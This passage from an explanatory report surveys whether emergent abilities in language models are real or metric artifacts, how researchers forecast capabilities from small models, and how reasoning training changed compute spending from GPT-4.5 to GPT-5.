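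A smooth curve drawn afterwards doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted the threshold. Wei noted that his group had already found loss on the right answers improving in small models while accuracy stayed flat. That had not enabled them to predict when accuracy would rise. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* that the Stanford paper doesn't explain how to tell which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, and that "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable".

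Barak's version of the objection is harder to answer. Forecasting with p^k requires knowing the steps in a task, and we may not know them for a task that no model has yet solved. Someone who could predict the next model's loss exactly might still not know which new tasks a tenfold increase in compute would make possible. Researchers have since forecast some jumps, but only over fairly small increases in compute. The longest-range forecast in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) covered a 4.3-fold increase.

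### Jumps that survive a smoother metric

Alex Tamkin, then a research scientist at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that some jumps remain even when the metric is smooth. Wei's best example is a BIG-bench task that involves the International Phonetic Alphabet. On that task, even the loss on the right answers, which should be the smoothest measure, bends sharply at a certain model size.

Translation from French to English, another common example, is less convincing. Researchers scored it with BLEU, which gives credit for runs of words that match a human translation. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that BLEU is itself abrupt. A translation with no matching run of four words can score zero even if it matches many shorter runs.

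Wei also pointed to tasks on which scores fall over several model sizes before they rise sharply. If p rises steadily, p^k rises too, so exact match alone could not have produced such a curve.

Smooth metrics can also mislead. On a four-option test where each option is right equally often, a model that always puts all its confidence in the first option gets an average Brier score of 1.5 (summing the squared errors on all four options). A model that spreads its confidence evenly gets 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model appears to improve on the first even though neither has learned anything about the questions. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) suspect that LaMDA's smooth gains came partly from spreading confidence more evenly. They estimate that only the largest LaMDA did better than an even guess, which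 would mean the jump was still there. This remains a conjecture because they had to infer how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores.

Hu and colleagues found a different kind of exception. If loss follows a scaling law, the success rate on a task should follow a definite curve as models grow, and it did on a programming test and two BIG-bench tasks. They then tried eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unnatural pattern from a few examples. On five, success grew smoothly but increasingly faster than the curve predicted. On the other three, the smallest models sometimes failed all 100,000 attempts, which left too few measurements to judge.

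Hu and colleagues proved that having more steps can't explain why growth on these tasks speeds up, if each step follows the scaling law. The easy steps improve early and the hardest one then limits performance, so needing several steps makes growth slow down. They guess that a model contains more than one way of solving such tasks, and that a better way takes over as the model grows. This fits the data, but their largest model had only 2.4 billion parameters and they used 20 questions per task.

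### Thresholds in loss, and a simpler explanation

Du and colleagues looked for jumps in scores as loss fell, instead of as model size grew. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks about every 43 billion tokens of training text. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, the math word problems of GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and C-Eval, a Chinese set of exam questions. On these, all three models did no better than guessing until their loss had fallen to about 2.2.

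On the two exam benchmarks, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models gave to the right option. It stayed flat and then rose at the same point as the scores, so multiple-choice grading hadn't created the threshold. Past the threshold, scores climbed gradually rather than jumping all at once.

The figure of 2.2 applies only to these models, because loss depends on the training text and on how a developer divides it into tokens. An earlier study of BIG-bench tasks put the turning point at a perplexity of 8, which is a loss of about 2.1, but it used different text, so the near match could be a coincidence.

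In the experiment, models of different sizes did equally well at the same loss, so a developer can reach a threshold with a smaller model by training it on more text. Du and colleagues cite Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, which beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less training compute. A threshold in loss, like one in model size, may therefore not keep poorer developers out for long. Du and colleagues also warned that further thresholds at lower loss are not guaranteed, and asked readers not to treat their paper as an argument for building larger models.

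Models with equal loss don't always have equal abilities. The survey cites Elhady and colleagues (2025), who found two models with matching perplexity but very different abilities on material unlike their training text.

Lu and colleagues (2023), whose work the survey also describes, suggested a simpler explanation: most emergent abilities are really one ability, learning from the examples in a prompt. They tested four families of models on 22 tasks without giving any solved examples, and the models did barely better than guessing on all but two tasks. The two exceptions were a test of knowledge about Hinduism, which depends on memory, and a task on the grammar of nonsense words.

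This would reduce a long list of surprising abilities to one, learning from examples, though someone would still have to explain why larger models do it when smaller ones don't. According to the survey, the result probably doesn't apply to newer reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a set of PhD-level science questions. But o3 was trained with extensive reinforcement learning, so its success doesn't show that Lu and colleagues were wrong about the older models.

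### Very small models and repeated runs

Abrupt changes also occur in models that cost almost nothing to train. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write like Shakespeare, one character at a time, and repeated the training from five different random starting points. About two-fifths of the way through training, the average length of the real words it produced rose quickly from about 1.5 letters to 2.5, although the loss curve stayed smooth.

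Hong and Hong present this as a genuine reorganisation and call it a "phase transition", the physics term for changes such as water freezing. They argue that their metrics are continuous, but they count a string of letters as a word only if every letter is right, which is exact match again. As the model gets better at single letters, three-letter words should appear late and then quickly. The change also happened during training at one model size, so it can't show what a larger model would gain.

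According to the survey, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and found that how well models learned the biographies changed abruptly both at a certain model size and at a certain share of biographies in the mix. These changes appeared in the loss, so a strict metric can't have caused them.

Sun and Wang (2025) instead compared thousands of published models. The survey reports that they found no sharp jump on any of twelve benchmarks, using 1,186 models for six of them and 4,569 for the rest. Their result describes the average model. If different models cross a threshold at different sizes, the average will rise gradually even though each model jumps.

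Something similar happens when researchers train one design many times. Zhao and colleagues trained models on addition, with about 200 runs at each size, and the runs split into those that learned the skill and those that didn't. To test whether exact match had caused the split, they replaced it with a continuous metric, the loss on the worst token in each answer, but the two groups remained.

They then took a half-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, reset its last layers and retrained it 80 times on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mix, most runs scored close to zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because they had not learned to reply with one of the options. At 10% the runs split into two groups, and above 20% all of them scored at least roughly 25%. Much of the jump therefore came from learning to answer in the right form, and a model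 that hasn't learned this may know more than its score reflects.

Differences between repeated runs can also explain some of the dips Wei described. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over a range of model sizes because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving.

Larger models usually succeeded more reliably. With 10% MMLU, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen scored at about the level of guessing or better in every run. But in an experiment on English grammar, some of the largest models still learned the wrong rule. Nobody can afford to train a frontier model 80 times to see how much luck matters. If luck affects frontier models in the same way, a company that can pay for only one run near a threshold might not get the ability it paid for, while a richer rival could train well past the threshold or try again.

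## Attempts to predict an ability before the model is trained

To test whether an ability is unpredictable, researchers can forecast it before training the model and then check the forecast. Rylan Schaeffer, who led the 2023 paper on metrics, was confident that such forecasts would succeed. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), he said that artificial general intelligence might have huge consequences, but "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

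### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

Two months earlier, OpenAI had published some forecasts of its own. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains that a training run as large as GPT-4's is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so the company wanted to use small runs to predict how the large one would turn out.

OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's final loss. It trained smaller models by the same method, each with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and measured their loss on a private collection of its own code. It then fitted the usual scaling law to the results and extended the curve to GPT-4. OpenAI made this forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without looking at any partial results, and the final loss was very close to the prediction.

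Forecasting an ability was harder. OpenAI chose HumanEval, a benchmark in which models write short programs in Python, and used models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute. For each problem it estimated the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts that succeed. It then fitted

average of −log(pass rate) = α/C^k

where C is training compute and α and k are positive constants. The logarithm picks up progress among success rates too low to show on an ordinary test. OpenAI registered its forecasts before training ended, using only information it had before training began. It sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one it plotted, and almost as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

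If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a thousandfold increase takes more than four years, so this is a long way ahead to predict. But the method works only on problems that the small models can solve at least once in a large number of attempts, which is why OpenAI left out the 15 hardest. A new ability would have shown up on those problems. OpenAI assumed that the same relation holds for them but could not check. It also could not try the method on BIG-bench, the best-known source of sudden jumps, because parts of that benchmark had accidentally got into GPT-4's training text.

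The report also describes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extrapolating from smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction of change. The model has to say whether a bet was worth taking. Suppose someone accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $20, and wins. It was still a bad bet, since on average it loses $88. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that in all the solved examples in the prompt, good bets happen to win and bad bets happen to lose, so a model can learn to judge a bet by its result. Models had been getting worse at the task as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

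People outside OpenAI could not repeat any of this, because the company withheld GPT-4's size and training compute. One outsider had tried to forecast GPT-4 from public information about GPT-3. In *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4*, this forecaster guessed that OpenAI's predictions were more accurate. The forecaster also criticized the whole approach for ignoring new techniques, such as GPT-4's ability to take images as input.

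### From compute to loss, and from loss to a score

OpenAI tied its coding score directly to compute. On most benchmarks that relation is noisy, so researchers often go through the loss instead. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, describe the usual two-stage fit:

1. Train several small models and measure their loss on the benchmark's own questions. Fit a scaling law that gives this loss as a function of compute.
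2. Plot the models' scores against their loss and fit an S-shaped curve, which starts at the level of guessing, climbs and then levels off.
3. Put the compute of the planned model into the first curve, and the loss that comes out into the second.

Here is an invented example. A benchmark has four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. The two fitted curves are

loss = 0.5 + 2/C^0.15

score = 25% + 75%/(1 + e^(10 × (loss − 1.2)))

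with C in multiples of the smallest model's compute.

| Training compute | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 25% |
| 10 | 1.92 | 25% |
| 100 | 1.50 | 28% |
| 1,000 (forecast) | 1.21 | 61% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.00 | 91% |

Suppose a developer has trained the first three models and is deciding whether to pay for the fourth. The loss has fallen throughout, and the two curves together predict that the fourth model will score 61%. From the scores alone, it would look like a waste of money, because a hundredfold increase in compute has raised them by only three points.

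Suppose the first curve is slightly off and the loss comes out at 1.26 instead of 1.21. The score is then 52%. If the loss were 1.16, the score would be 70%. An error of 4% in the loss moves the score by nine points in either direction because the fourth model is on the steepest part of the S. The same error of 0.05 would move the third model's score by two points at most. About 1.6 times as much compute would make up for the higher loss. A forecaster may therefore know roughly how much compute an ability needs and still be badly wrong about a particular model's score.

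The example also makes prediction easier by assuming that the developer knows the S-curve. Scores of 25%, 25% and 28% fit many S-curves, some of which climb much later than others. The second stage needs models whose scores have already started to climb. Even then, the result can depend on the starting values and settings of the fitting procedure, as Truong and colleagues note.

Errors in predicted loss tend to grow as predictions extend further beyond the training runs they are based on. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to several independent samples of small training runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because each sample gave a different estimate of the lowest loss that scaling could reach. The S-curve used to convert loss into task performance then magnifies these errors.

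The two-stage fit therefore predicts further ahead on some benchmarks than on others. Truong and colleagues tested it on an easier task than predicting an exact score. They used smaller models to predict which of 25 mixtures of training text would give the best results at 1 billion parameters. The two-stage fit did this well on MMLU and on two sets of school science questions, provided that it used the probability of the right option instead of the share of correct answers. Ranking mixtures at 1 billion parameters is useful to a developer, but it falls far short of forecasting a new ability in a frontier model.

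### Forecasting one ability from others

Most researchers can't afford to train a series of models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on the others, so Ruan and colleagues could reduce each model's scores to three numbers and keep about 97% of the variation. The first, roughly a weighted average of all the benchmarks, accounts for nearly 80% by itself.

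Within a model family, this first number rises in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so a plot of score against compute looks messy when it mixes models from several developers. The last step is to fit an S-curve that predicts the score on the task of interest from the three numbers, using only weaker models, and then extend it to stronger ones.

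They tried this on four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two language tasks, they fitted the curve to models trained with no more compute than Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then used it to forecast the scores of models trained with more. The forecasts were accurate, even though many of the weaker models scored only slightly above chance. Forecasts from training compute alone were much worse. For the arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the compute limit to a quarter of its original value, because too many models below the original limit were already close to perfect. Even the original limit is only about a quarter of the compute used to train the largest GPT-3, so the compute thresholds reported in 2022 had already fallen considerably.

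The same method used models with much lower scores to forecast GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model takes many actions in a row. Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models. These included the largest Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, 58 times as many as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The curves for the emergent tasks remained accurate.

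The result from Ruan and colleagues is strong evidence that one ability can be predicted from others, which is slightly different from predicting it before training. To place a new model on the curve, the forecaster needs its scores on the standard benchmarks, which requires training the model first. The result suggests that the four "emergent" tasks draw on the same general abilities as ordinary benchmarks and don't need a separate explanation. A developer could use the method to forecast an ability before training by first extrapolating the standard scores from compute within its own family of models, but this would add a second source of error.

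### Moving the threshold within reach

Both methods struggle when every existing model is still guessing. Charlie Snell and colleagues at UC Berkeley took on that case in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Fine-tuning is extra training on solved examples of a particular task. They found that it brings the threshold forward, so that a model too weak to do the task from a prompt can do it after fine-tuning, and that more examples bring it further forward. This gives the forecaster something to measure:

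1. Save copies of a small model at many points during its pretraining. Fine-tune each copy on several different amounts of task data.
2. For each amount of data, find the loss at which scores leave the floor. Snell and colleagues fitted a flat line that turns into a straight slope and took the corner as the threshold.
3. Fit a curve to the way the threshold moves as the amount of data shrinks.
4. Follow that curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. Its value there is the predicted threshold for models that nobody has fine-tuned.

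They applied this to the 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and compared the predictions with results from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one. They then left out the later copies of the small model to see how early the method would have worked. The last column below converts their results into time, assuming compute grows fivefold a year.

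| Benchmark | How far ahead, in compute | Equivalent in months |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 11 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 3.9 times | 10 |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 2.3 times | 6 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times | 5 |

Several months' warning would be useful, but these tests were easier than a real forecast because the larger models already existed and their results could be checked. On GSM8K, one attempt failed between two that succeeded. The method is also designed only to predict when scores should start to rise, and gives a developer little information about how quickly they will do so.

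Snell and colleagues made one forecast about models that did not exist. Even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved only 0.16% of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. They predicted that scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion, if Meta kept the same training text. Testing this would require Meta to train such a model. They also noted that their results fall far short of OpenAI's thousandfold forecast, but OpenAI's small models could already solve the problems occasionally, while theirs could not do the task at all without fine-tuning.

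### Why many scores resist forecasting

A year after saying that we should be able to see general intelligence coming, Schaeffer studied why forecasters often failed to predict much simpler abilities. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and looked for the step at which predictability disappears.

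Researchers traced the difficulty of predicting multiple-choice scores to the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, each wrong option gets 0.2 and the model answers correctly. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers incorrectly. The probability of the right answer is the same in both cases, so predicting it perfectly isn't enough to predict the score.

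Researchers measured how closely results on each of a set of science questions followed training compute, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. About 90% of the questions scored above 0.75 when the result was the logarithm of the probability that the model gave the right answer, out of everything it might have written. The share fell to 40% when they counted only the listed options, which made the result depend on the wrong answers too. It fell further when they marked answers simply right or wrong. The Brier score, the smooth metric that had made some jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, did not restore the close match with compute.

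A larger test doesn't solve the problem either, because these shifts don't cancel out as random errors do. The forecaster would have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. The researchers saw some hope because right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as models grow. But for a given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

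In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and sorted them by how scores changed as loss fell. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores fell, changed direction, jumped, or showed too much noise or too little trend to be useful.

Tasks with a jump count as irregular here even if an S-curve describes them well, and some of the irregularity comes from the experiments, so the 61% figure is not the chance of a surprise. Scores on CommonsenseQA followed a clear trend in one study but went up and down in another, which gave the models fewer answer choices and differed in other details. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend among models with similar losses but a clearer one across a wider range. Results can also depend on the text used to measure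 loss. On one reading test, the better of two training collections became the worse one when the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web pages. Better experiments can remove some of this uncertainty, but forecasters have to establish the trend again for each task and set-up.

### Cheaper and more careful forecasts in 2026

Some of the difficulty in prediction comes from poorly tuned small models. Lourie and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 to 34 million parameters, tiny by current standards, with many combinations of settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. With 4 or 16 combinations at each size, they could not find a usable scaling law. With 64 they found one, and with 256 it was accurate enough to predict the loss of a model with 268 million parameters. Small models turned out to be much more sensitive to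 their settings than larger ones. Searching this many combinations is practical because a single run at 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 65,536 runs at 4 million.

Lourie and colleagues point out that experiments, rather than the final training run, now account for most of the cost of developing a model. If developers can settle design questions with tiny models, those with less money can do so too, which affects the cost of staying at the frontier.

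However, their results concern loss, which they link to ability only when the training text stays the same. In that case, models with equal loss have equal abilities. When the text changes, equal loss no longer implies equal abilities, and the paper offers no reliable substitute. Developers often change their training text from one model to the next, and they add reinforcement learning afterwards, which these forecasts don't cover.

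Truong and colleagues' 2026 method instead reduces the amount of testing needed. It uses the same formula as the Epoch Capabilities Index, but gives a separate difficulty and slope to each question rather than each benchmark. The researchers estimate these values from models that have already taken the test. A new model then needs to answer only 50 questions per benchmark, which the method picks to suit the model's level. Ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so the forecaster extends that line to predict a future model's ability, then calculates its expected score from the questions' difficulties.

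Truong and colleagues compared this method with the two-stage fit on ten benchmarks, using 6,612 saved copies of models with up to 1 billion parameters. It matched the two-stage fit on the three benchmarks where that fit already worked well, and did better on four others. On the remaining three it found no useful trend, which they attribute to the questions being about equally hard. The method could also use a model's answers to easy questions to predict its results on harder ones of the same kind, which is closer to the forecast that someone worried about new abilities would want.

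Stanford HAI's *New Approach to Scaling Laws Could Change How AI Models Are Trained* (2026) suggests that the method could save millions of dollars in training costs. However, the paper measures a reduction in the number of questions asked, not in training costs, and someone still has to train the small models. Sanmi Koyejo, the senior researcher, expects the method to help universities most. It needs answers from earlier models to estimate a question's difficulty, so it suits established benchmarks and is of little use for new tasks.

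### Forecasts need a task to forecast

Averages, such as loss, are the safest thing to predict. Researchers who pooled dozens of benchmarks also found clearer trends than on single tasks. But Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) warn in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* that a clean overall trend can hide widening or narrowing gaps between different kinds of text. The prospects for predicting performance on a single task are good if models have begun to succeed at it, even rarely, and fair if reaching the threshold would take a few times more compute.

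All of these methods require someone to choose a task first. OpenAI needed programming problems with automatic checks, Ruan and colleagues needed scores from existing models, and Snell and colleagues needed solved examples to train on. None of the methods can show which abilities to look for, and nobody had forecast the rise in hacking skill that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

A company deciding on its next training run can therefore estimate how much the new model will improve on tasks its customers already care about, and it can partly measure the error in that estimate using its own smaller models. It has no such estimate for entirely new abilities.

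## GPT-4.5 and the reasoning models: two ways of spending more

Within six months, OpenAI released two kinds of model that used extra compute in different ways. In September 2024 it introduced o1-preview, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason through a problem at length before answering. In February 2025 it released GPT-4.5, its largest model up to then, which it had trained with a much bigger pretraining run and which answers without that reasoning step. OpenAI published scores for both kinds on some of the same benchmarks, so outsiders can compare the results of the two kinds of spending.

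### What the larger pretraining run bought

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The middle of those ranges implies a cost of about $400 million, or 8% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on compute for research and training in 2024.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares the model with GPT-4o, its previous general model, and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

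| Benchmark | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| PhD-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| School competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |
| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |

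GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o in every row of the table and did far better on factual questions than either GPT-4o or o3-mini. But o3-mini was well ahead in mathematics and was also better at repairing software.

GPT-4.5's benchmark scores seem to be about what a forecaster would have predicted from its pretraining compute, so they don't support the conclusion newspapers and investors drew, that scaling had stopped working. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, an essay on Substack, estimated how benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute from Meta's eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months of each other. GPT-4.5, which had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, landed on the extended trend or slightly above it. Some of GPT-4.5's gain over GPT-4 must come from better methods, since the models came out nearly two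 years apart and OpenAI credits changes in design as well as compute.

OpenAI's announcement also makes the claim about thresholds: "With every new order of magnitude of compute comes novel capabilities." But it doesn't identify any new capability in GPT-4.5. OpenAI wrote that it was still exploring what the model could do, and stressed that conversation with it felt more natural. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's between 57% and 63% of the time, depending on the kind of question. That is an improvement, but hardly an ability that smaller models lacked.

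GPT-4.5's price made its improvement hard to sell. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* lists $75 for a million input tokens and $150 for a million output tokens, which Fortune (2025) put at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o. Fortune also noted that the model's technical paper at first included the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", which OpenAI deleted within hours.

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company told developers on 14 April 2025, less than seven weeks after releasing GPT-4.5, that it would withdraw the model from its API, the service through which other firms' programs use its models. Access ended on 14 July. OpenAI recommended GPT-4.1 as the replacement, which costs $2 per million input tokens. Epoch AI rates the two models almost equally on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), at 137.2 points for GPT-4.5 and 137.4 for GPT-4.1. ChatGPT users kept GPT-4.5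 until 26 June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

OpenAI may have been disappointed too. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, said in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes the company found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. If so, Anthropic had already done better than GPT-4.5 in coding, the most valuable market, with less pretraining.

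### Teaching a model to work through a problem

Large models were already known to do better when prompted to write out their steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. But a model that has only learned to predict text imitates how people write, and people seldom write down their false starts. Reinforcement learning gives the model practice at solving problems. OpenAI has published little about its procedure for o1, but in the general method the model makes several attempts at each problem, each with long written working, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes everything in the successful attempts more likely, including the working.

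The training program rewards whatever reasoning led to a right answer, so nobody has to write example solutions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned in this way to notice and correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones, and drop an approach that was failing.

Scores rose most on problems that take many steps. On the AIME competition, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems, o1-preview 44.6% and the full o1 74.4%. In simulated programming contests, GPT-4o placed in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th. On MMLU exam questions, which depend more on knowledge, the score rose only from 88.0% for GPT-4o to 92.3% for o1. On some writing tasks, people did not prefer o1-preview's answers to GPT-4o's.

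OpenAI's graphs show o1's AIME score rising smoothly with the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning, and also with the compute used to answer. Extra compute used in these ways improved the model's mathematics more than it did on the previous scaling curve. Someone who followed only OpenAI's releases would have seen this gradual improvement as a jump in a single day.

Models with this training can score much higher when they use more compute to answer. When o1 answered each AIME problem 64 times and OpenAI took the most common answer, the score rose from 74% to 83%. Using a separate scoring program to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. A version of o1 with extra training in programming scored 213 points at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362,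 enough for a gold medal.

The same method did little for GPT-4o, whose AIME score rose from 9.3% to 13.4% with 64 attempts. This makes it difficult to tell how much of the reasoning models' improvement came from training and how much from longer thinking. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and covers AI, attributed more than two-thirds of it to longer thinking. That calculation may be correct, but GPT-4o's result suggests that extra attempts help little unless a model has been trained to use them.

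### Why GPT-5 needed less training compute

The reasoning training cost little compared with GPT-4.5. In estimating OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI assumed that the reinforcement learning behind o1 and its relatives used between 1% and 30% as much compute as training their base models, which it presumed were GPT-4o and its smaller version.

This affected OpenAI's choices for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Each whole-numbered GPT model had used about a hundred times the training compute of the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 broke this pattern and probably used less than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-5 is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Ten times its estimate for GPT-4 would be about 2 × 10^26, the top of that range.

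Epoch AI's explanation compares the gains from extra spending on pretraining with those from extra spending on the training that follows. Suppose a developer spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training, a ratio typical of models before late 2024. Tripling the pretraining budget costs another $400 million, while tripling the later training budget costs another $4 million. With the new methods, tripling the later training budget helped at least as much as tripling the pretraining budget. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training let a developer cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance, so $22 million would achieve what had taken $202 million. It calls this estimate rough because the data are limited and the reduction varies between benchmarks.

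OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same training, but that would have taken many experiments on a model that is slow and expensive to run, and more good practice problems than the company had. Anthropic's models were also beating OpenAI's at coding at the time. So OpenAI pushed the method as far as it could on a smaller model.

The saving applied only to the final training run. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports and projections, that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Working out how to train GPT-5 probably cost more than working out how to train GPT-4.5. This matters for concentration because a rival that learns the finished training method can skip many of the experiments. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months after o1-preview.

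The cheap gains also could not continue indefinitely. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers were increasing this later stage of training tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of the pretraining budget equals that budget after eight months, and from then on another tripling costs about as much as any other large training run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

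Over this period, the best models were mostly not the ones from the largest training runs. The compute used in the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, but most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. Some models that used more, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat them.

### A change of slope or a jump?

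If the new training made that much difference, general measures of ability should show it. Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the ECI using 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It took the 17 models that set a record when they were released and fitted their scores in two ways, with a single straight line and with two lines that meet at a bend. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend and kept the one that gave the smallest errors.

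The two lines fit best with the change in slope at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 after it, or 1.85 times as fast. Epoch AI then repeated the fit on random samples of the data. In 90% of the samples, the speed-up was between 1.3 and 3.1 times, and the date was between March 2023 and August 2024. Two lines fit better than one in 90% of samples by one standard test, and in about 80% by another that penalizes the added bend more heavily. This is decent evidence that progress accelerated, though it rests on rather few data points.

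The date is odd, however. Even the latest plausible bend comes before o1-preview, which Epoch AI regards as part of the cause. The method may explain this. Because the two lines have to meet, they can't represent a sudden step, and a step in September 2024 would pull the bend back to an earlier month. The record scores themselves suggest something of the kind:

| Record holders | ECI | Points a year |
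|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 125.8 to 130.0 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1 (December 2024) | 130.0 to 142.3 | 25 |
| o1 to Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 142.3 to 154.0 | 13 |

The step in the middle is large. If it had been the only change, progress would then have returned to its old pace of 8.3 points a year, and the record in November 2025 would have been about 150. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154, with a 90% interval of 151.5 to 158.4. So there was probably a jump when reasoning models arrived and faster progress afterwards. I would not rely too heavily on this table, though, because it starts with GPT-4, which was itself a big advance and makes the first period look slow. GPT-4's score is also uncertain by many points.

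METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, began growing faster in the same year. Epoch AI dates the change to October 2024 and finds growth about 40% faster afterwards. METR (2026) re-estimated the trend in January 2026, using 228 tasks instead of 170. It found that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, which is 3.6-fold growth a year. The doubling time was 131 days since 2023 (with an interval of 107 to 161), or about 7-fold growth a year, and 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold.

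Those figures depend on the choice of tasks. With the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which is tenfold growth a year. The new set lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, to 3 hours 34 minutes, so the measured growth between the two models is faster. METR had timed people on only five of the new set's 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest.

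A later test, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and compared how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. This test corrects a weakness of the first analysis, which had compared the bend only with a straight line and not with a smooth, continuously steepening curve.

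### How small gains per step lengthen a task

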